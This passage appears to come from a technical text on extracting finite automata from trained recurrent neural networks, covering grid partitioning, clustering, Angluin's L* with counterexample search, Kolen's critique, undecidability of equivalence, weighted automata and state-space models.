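A recurrent network works similarly, since its hidden state and the current input determine its next hidden state. But a hidden state is a list of numbers that can take a vast number of values, so extracting an automaton requires deciding which hidden states count as the same. In automata theory, two states are equivalent if they lead to the same answers for every possible continuation of the string.

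### Dividing the hidden states into cells

The best-known early method divides the space of hidden states into a grid. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described a version in 1992:

1. Run strings through the trained network and record the hidden state after each symbol.
2. Divide the range of every hidden unit, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell.
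3. Treat each cell that the network reaches as a state of the automaton.
4. For each cell and symbol, record which cell the network moves to. Mark a cell as accepting if the network answers "yes" there.
5. Merge equivalent states.

The invented values below are for a parity network with two hidden units. With q = 2, a unit's value counts as 0 if it is below 0.5 and as 1 otherwise.

| String read so far | Hidden state | Cell | Network's answer |
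|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.1, 0.2 | 00 | no |
| 0 | 0.2, 0.7 | 01 | no |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 10 | yes |
| 00 | 0.1, 0.8 | 01 | no |
| 01 | 0.8, 0.3 | 10 | yes |
| 10 | 0.8, 0.2 | 10 | yes |
| 11 | 0.2, 0.9 | 01 | no |

The network reaches three cells. It outputs "no" in cells 00 and 01, and from either one it moves to cell 01 after a 0 and to cell 10 after a 1. Merging these two cells leaves the two-state parity automaton.

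Giles and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated ten-state automaton, which they did not look at until they had finished. They trained networks with six or ten hidden units on 1,000 strings and extracted automata with several values of q. A ten-state automaton appeared repeatedly, while most of the others were very large and appeared only once. They chose the ten-state automaton, which was correct.

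The networks usually made mistakes on less than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, whereas the automaton made none. The automaton therefore described the rule behind the data better than it described the networks' mistakes.

#### How the number of cells grows

Dividing the range of each of N hidden units into q intervals gives q^N cells. With two intervals per unit, three units give 8 cells and a hundred give about 10^30. A network visits only some of these cells, but even those can be too many to explore.

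Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this method with q = 2 on networks with 50 to 500 hidden units per layer. After 1,000 seconds it had not produced a complete automaton for any of them. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states, and almost every string of 1,000 symbols led to a transition that the method had not explored.

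Clustering algorithms avoid the grid by grouping nearby hidden states. K-means, for example, sorts the recorded hidden states into K groups, and each group becomes a state of the automaton. The method works with many hidden units, but the user has to choose K in advance. If K is too small, one group may contain hidden states that behave differently.

### Learning an automaton from queries

Weiss and colleagues instead based their method on the L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a string belongs to the language, meaning the set of strings that get the answer "yes". An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly. A trained network can answer membership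 queries directly.

L* records the network's outputs in a table. Each row stands for the beginning of a string, each column stands for an ending, and each entry is the network's output for the two joined together. If two rows differ anywhere, their beginnings must lead to different states.

Suppose a network accepts exactly those strings that do not contain 000. L* could learn the automaton like this:

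1. The network accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so nothing separates them yet. L* proposes an automaton with one state, which accepts everything.
2. The equivalence check returns 000 as a counterexample. L* adds the ending 00, which separates the empty string from 0, because the network accepts 00 but rejects 000.
3. The new proposal has two states but still accepts everything, so 000 is a counterexample again. L* adds the ending 0, which separates 0 from 00. It then finds that 000 needs a state of its own.
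4. The next proposal has four states and is correct.

| Beginning | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 00 | yes | no | no |
| 000 | no | no | no |

Three of the four rows stand for strings that don't contain 000 and end in zero, one or two 0s. The fourth stands for strings that already contain 000. L* also has to check where each state goes after another 0 or 1. In total, it makes membership queries on only 19 different strings.

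#### Finding counterexamples

Running the network on strings can't settle an equivalence query, because no finite number of strings covers every case. If the automaton is nearly right, random testing may take a long time to find a string on which it differs from the network. Weiss and colleagues instead compare the proposed automaton with an abstraction of the network, which is a rough division of its hidden states into cells. The abstraction starts as a single cell containing every hidden state.

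The method runs the same strings through the automaton and the network. Any string they classify differently is a counterexample. The method also looks for cells that correspond to two different states of the automaton. L* always builds the smallest automaton that fits its table, so some ending must lead to different results from those two states. The method adds this ending to the strings that led to the cell and runs them through the network. If the network and the automaton classify any of these strings differently, the method has found a counterexample. Otherwise, the automaton is right and the cell is too coarse, so the method splits it in two.

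Each split after the first adds only one cell, however many hidden units there are. The first split uses the ten hidden units that differ most and can create about 1,000 cells. Without this larger first split, the method tended to stop too early. Weiss and colleagues store the splits in a decision tree whose tests apply to the hidden state, although nobody has to read this tree.

The search ends when the automaton and the abstraction agree, or when it reaches a time limit. Agreement does not prove that the automaton matches the network, since both can be wrong in the same way. In one experiment, the method accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language.

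#### How this differs from TREPAN

TREPAN and L* both submit complete inputs to the network and use its outputs, but they choose the inputs differently. TREPAN draws thousands of inputs at random from a model of the data and uses statistics to choose a test for the tree. L* constructs each string to check whether two prefixes lead to the same state, so a single output can add a state to the automaton.

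This makes L* efficient when the network has learned a simple rule exactly, but L* also gives a rare mistake by the network the same weight as a common pattern. TREPAN can leave out the mistake and use its few nodes for common inputs. Limiting the number of states in L* would not have the same effect, because the algorithm does not add the most useful states first.

TREPAN also never examines the network's internals. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* classes Weiss and colleagues' method as pedagogical, meaning that it treats the network as a black box, but this is true only of its membership queries. Its search for counterexamples uses the network's hidden states, although it works with any recurrent architecture.

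### When the query method works

Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on random languages whose automata had five or ten states. Within 30 seconds, the method recovered the original language from 36 of them. It also extracted small automata with fidelity above 99% from many of the others. However, the automaton extracted from one network trained on a ten-state language had 155 states, and the method had not finished by the time limit.

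They also trained two networks on balanced parentheses, in which every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. Letters could appear anywhere in the strings. On these networks, they compared their search for counterexamples with random sampling, giving each 400 seconds.

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Deepest nesting learned | Fidelity on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | abstraction | 8 | 99.98% |
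| GRU | random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | abstraction | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

The abstraction produced short counterexamples such as "(())" and "((()))", from which L* learned deeper nesting. Random sampling seldom found a counterexample because random strings rarely contain deep nesting.

The method did badly on a network that recognized simple email addresses. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the search soon found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. L* kept adding states to account for such mistakes, and after 178 seconds it produced an automaton with 134 states. This automaton did little better than chance on the training strings.

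The automaton did not describe the network well, but extracting it exposed real mistakes that random sampling failed to find in 400 seconds. A user can therefore learn something about a network even if the resulting automaton is useless as a description. In another case, the automaton was accurate even though the network made mistakes. The network was trained on strings that had to contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, but it also accepted "aca11". Its extracted automaton matched it on all the training strings, but had 118 states, too many for most people to read.

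### Results on the Tomita grammars

The correct automata for the seven Tomita grammars are known and have at most six states, so an extracted automaton is easy to check. Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU on each grammar and recovered all seven automata, each in under two seconds.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, used clustering instead. They studied second-order networks, which multiply each hidden unit's activation by each input unit's activation. When only one input unit is on at a time, the network in effect has a separate table of weights for each symbol, much as an automaton has a separate set of transitions for each symbol.

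For each grammar, they trained ten networks from different random starting states and ran k-means for each one with every K from 3 to 15, giving 130 extractions. On average across the grammars, 75% of these produced a correct automaton. The rate was 100% for the grammar that accepts only strings of 1s and 50% for grammar 3, which restricts how runs of 1s and 0s can follow each other.

The choice of K explains part of the failure rate. The correct automata extracted for grammar 3 had six states, one more than usual, because the training strings had a minimum length. An automaton built from three, four or five clusters can't have six states, so 3 of the 13 settings were bound to fail. A user who tried only larger values of K would have had a higher success rate.

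#### Correct automata can be unfaithful

Wang and colleagues also found that an extracted automaton could be correct when the network was not. For the grammar that forbids 000, a network trained for 40 passes through the data classified every short test string correctly. On strings of 200 symbols, its accuracy fell below 1%, while the automaton's was 100%. The automaton therefore described the rule that the network had learned for short strings, but it disagreed with the network on more than 99% of the long ones.

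Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute such failures to unstable hidden states. Small errors build up as the network reads more symbols, until two states become indistinguishable. They show how to set the weights of a second-order network to prevent this. Trained networks do not always have the problem. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports that networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, at lengths up to 1,000.

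To validate a network, the user therefore has to measure fidelity on strings as long as those the network will read in use.

#### Which networks give correct automata

*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* repeated the clustering experiment with five types of network, again with 130 extractions for each type and grammar. On the simpler grammars, every type gave some correct automata. Grammars 5 and 6 were the hardest. Grammar 5 requires even numbers of both 0s and 1s, and grammar 6 requires the difference between the two counts to be a multiple of three. Only second-order networks and a similar type called MI-RNNs gave correct automata for these two grammars. LSTMs and GRUs gave none, although they learned the training strings faster than the other types.

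Yet Weiss and colleagues recovered both grammars from GRUs, which suggests that the problem was the clustering rather than the GRUs. K-means groups hidden states by distance, and the paper suggests that LSTMs and GRUs may not separate their states by distance. Two hidden states can be close together and still lead to different answers, and L* separates states by those answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the GRUs differed in size and training.

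### Kolen's objection

All these methods assume that a trained network behaves like a finite automaton. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that methods based on this assumption can produce automata that reflect the observer's choices more than the network.

#### Small differences that grow

Some systems amplify tiny differences. In one of Kolen's examples, each step doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. An observer records only whether the result is in the lower, middle or upper third. Starting from 0.10, the values are 0.20, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.60. Starting from 0.11, they are 0.22, 0.44, 0.88 and 0.76. The observer's records are the same for the first three steps and differ at the fourth, where 0.60 is in the middle third and 0.76 is in the upper third.

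Smaller cells do not solve this, because doubling stretches the widest cell to twice its width, so no single cell can hold the result. The extracted table will always have some state with more than one possible successor, even though the system is deterministic.

Kolen showed that a recurrent network can behave in the same way. He took a network with three hidden units and started it from 1,000 hidden states, all within 0.01 of one point. After seven steps they no longer all gave the same output, and after 50 they had spread over the whole range of states the network visits.

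Other networks shrink differences. Suppose a hidden unit halves its activation at every step and adds the current bit:

h_t = h_(t−1)/2 + x_t

If its activation starts at 0, it always stays below 2. Dividing this range into two equal cells gives an automaton that remembers the last bit, four cells give one that remembers the last two bits, and eight cells the last three. Each automaton is deterministic, but its number of states depends on how many cells the observer chooses.

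Merging equivalent states can remove this arbitrariness. If the network outputs "yes" when h_t is at least 1, its output depends only on the last bit, and merging reduces all three automata to the same two-state automaton. Kolen's objection is therefore strongest for networks that amplify differences, or when the observer also chooses which outputs to record.

#### What the observer records

Kolen's other example is about that choice. An observer watches a dot on a turning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The record alternates between runs of "left" and "right" of nearly equal length. Together, the records of wheels that turn at different speeds form a language that no finite automaton can recognize, because the automaton would have to compare runs of unlimited length. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same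 wheels produce a language in a still more complex class.

This example is less of a problem for a network that classifies strings, because its "yes" and "no" answers determine what the observer records, and nobody has to combine records from several networks.

#### Replies to the objection

Wang and colleagues responded to Kolen with their 130 extractions per grammar. With enough clusters, the random starting states hardly affected the result. But Wang and colleagues chose each starting state before training, so the network could adapt to it, whereas Kolen's point was about nearby hidden states in a trained network. Their results show that extraction is reliable for second-order networks that have learned simple grammars, but do not rule out the problem Kolen described in other networks.

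The query method is better because it uses cells only to look for counterexamples, and every state in the final automaton is based on actual strings for which the network gave different outputs. Poorly chosen cells can make the method miss a difference, but they can't add a state that the network's outputs don't support. If the network amplifies differences, the automaton would keep growing, which would at least alert the user.

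Developers can also build discrete states into the network. Das and Mozer added a clustering step to the training of a recurrent network. They assumed that the task needs a finite set of states and that inaccurate weights add noise to them, so the clustering step estimates the correct state from the noisy one. Like tree regularization, this method can't explain a network that is already in use.

Kolen accepted that his objection matters less to someone who wants only the automaton and plans to discard the network. He also pointed out that algorithms such as Angluin's already learn automata without a network. However, those algorithms need a teacher that answers queries. With only a fixed set of labelled strings, finding the smallest matching automaton is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. A trained network can act as the teacher, though it may give wrong answers.

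### Why an exact comparison may be impossible

Weiss and colleagues suspected that no practical method could decide whether an automaton matches a network exactly. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Marzouk and de la Higuera proved results of this kind for networks that assign a weight, such as a probability, to every string.

Their main result is that no procedure can decide in every case whether a recurrent network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and unlimited numerical precision is equivalent to a given automaton. Such a network can carry out any computer program. The proof takes an arbitrary program and builds a network that runs it while reading a string of a's. As long as the program has not stopped, the network gives a string of n a's the weight 1/2^(n+1), which is the same weight a certain one-state automaton gives it.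 The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent only if the program never stops, and Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every program.

They also cite an earlier proof by Chen and colleagues that no procedure can decide whether such a network gives any string a weight above a chosen cut-off. If "above the cut-off" counts as "yes", this is the same as deciding whether the network matches an automaton that rejects every string. Restricting the network to yes-or-no answers therefore does not make the general problem easier.

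Limiting the comparison to strings of at most m symbols makes it possible, but no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time. The prospects are better when the network's weights are true probabilities that add up to 1. One can then find out whether any string's probability differs by more than c between the two models:

1. List strings one by one and compare their probabilities.
2. Stop with "yes" if a difference exceeds c.
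3. Stop with "no" once the listed strings account for at least 1 − c of the total probability in both models. Every other string then has a probability of at most c in each, so the difference can't exceed c.

The list may be extremely long. If the user sets a maximum string length, the problem is NP-hard, even for LSTMs, GRUs and networks that store each number in two bits.

These are worst-case results. On a real computer, a network with 100 hidden units of 32 bits each has at most 2^3200 hidden states, so an exact automaton always exists, but it could be far too large to build. The results mean that users can't expect a general program to certify that an automaton matches its network. They can still estimate its fidelity on a random sample of strings, as they can for a tree.

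### Languages that need counting

Balanced parentheses show a limit of the automata themselves. After an automaton reads some opening parentheses, its state has to record how many are still open. If it has k states, then two of the strings with 0 to k opening parentheses must lead to the same state. The automaton then gives the same answer for both strings when the same number of closing parentheses follows, even when that number balances only one of them. A finite automaton can therefore handle only a limited nesting depth. A depth of eight takes ten states, one for each number of open parentheses from 0 to 8 and one for strings that can no longer be accepted.

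This is why Weiss and colleagues' automata kept growing one level at a time. A better description would add a counter that goes up at "(" and down at ")". Marzouk and de la Higuera cite later work by Weiss and others, which found that LSTMs can use hidden units as counters, while GRUs and simple recurrent networks cannot with limited precision. An LSTM's count is still limited, because in standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 stops having any effect at about 16.8 million.

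#### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton gives each string a number instead of "yes" or "no", so it suits networks that output probabilities. Every transition has a weight, and every state has a starting weight and a final weight. The weight of a path is the product of the starting weight of its first state, the weights of its transitions, and the final weight of its last state. The string's value is the sum of the weights of all its possible paths.

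Such an automaton can use two states, A and B, to count the 1s in a string. Every path starts in A and must end in B. A path can stay in either state on any symbol, but it can move from A to B only on a 1. All these weights are 1. In a string with three 1s, a path can switch states at any of the three, so the string has three paths and a value of 3. An ordinary automaton would need a new state for each count.

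Users can extract weighted automata from a table like the one in L*, with the network's numbers as entries. For the number of 1s, part of the table is:

| Beginning | Nothing added | 1 added | 11 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last row is twice the middle row minus the top row, and every further row is also a combination of the top two. Because only two rows are independent, two states are enough. Spectral learning, which Ayache and colleagues applied to recurrent networks in 2019, uses this link between independent rows and states. Marzouk and de la Higuera also describe an extension of L* to probabilistic automata and a regression-based method by Okudono and colleagues, which has no theoretical guarantee.

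Weighted automata can describe more networks than ordinary automata, but they are harder to read because a reader may have to add up many paths for a single string, some with negative weights. An ordinary automaton follows one path for each string.

### Controllers and newer sequence models

A recurrent controller chooses an action at every step, so an automaton extracted from it needs an output at every step. A Moore machine attaches an output to each state, and a Mealy machine attaches one to each transition. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extracted Moore machines from a network that predicts language, with an algorithm that does not use the network's wiring or weights.

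Suppose a robot drives along a corridor, passes a light that points left or right, and later has to turn that way at a junction. A Mealy machine needs three states, for "no light yet", "left" and "right", and chooses the action from the state and what the robot currently sees. A Moore machine needs two more states, one for turning left and one for turning right. Either machine shows exactly what the controller has to remember. A tree that tests only the current camera image could not show this.

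Real controllers usually receive continuous measurements, so the user has to divide the observations into a finite alphabet, as well as the hidden states into a finite set. One option is to round both to a few values inside the network and retrain it, much as Setiono and Liu did with feedforward networks. The user also has to test the automaton while it controls the robot, as with a tree that replaces a controller.

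State-space models, a newer type of sequence model, also update a fixed-size state at each step, so both the grid method and the query method can be applied to them. The halving unit above is a very simple state-space model. A state-space model can compute parity with a single number that starts at 1, if it multiplies that number by −1 for each 1 it reads and leaves it unchanged for each 0. Dividing the number's values into two cells, positive and negative, then gives the exact automaton.

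Transformers have no hidden state of fixed size to divide into cells, so Weiss and colleagues' search for counterexamples cannot be applied to them directly. L* can still put membership queries to a transformer that classifies strings, and the user can look for counterexamples by random sampling, but the parentheses experiment suggests that sampling would miss many differences between the transformer and the extracted automaton. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, L* would also need 50,000 transitions from every state, so the user would first have to restrict the queries to a small set of words.
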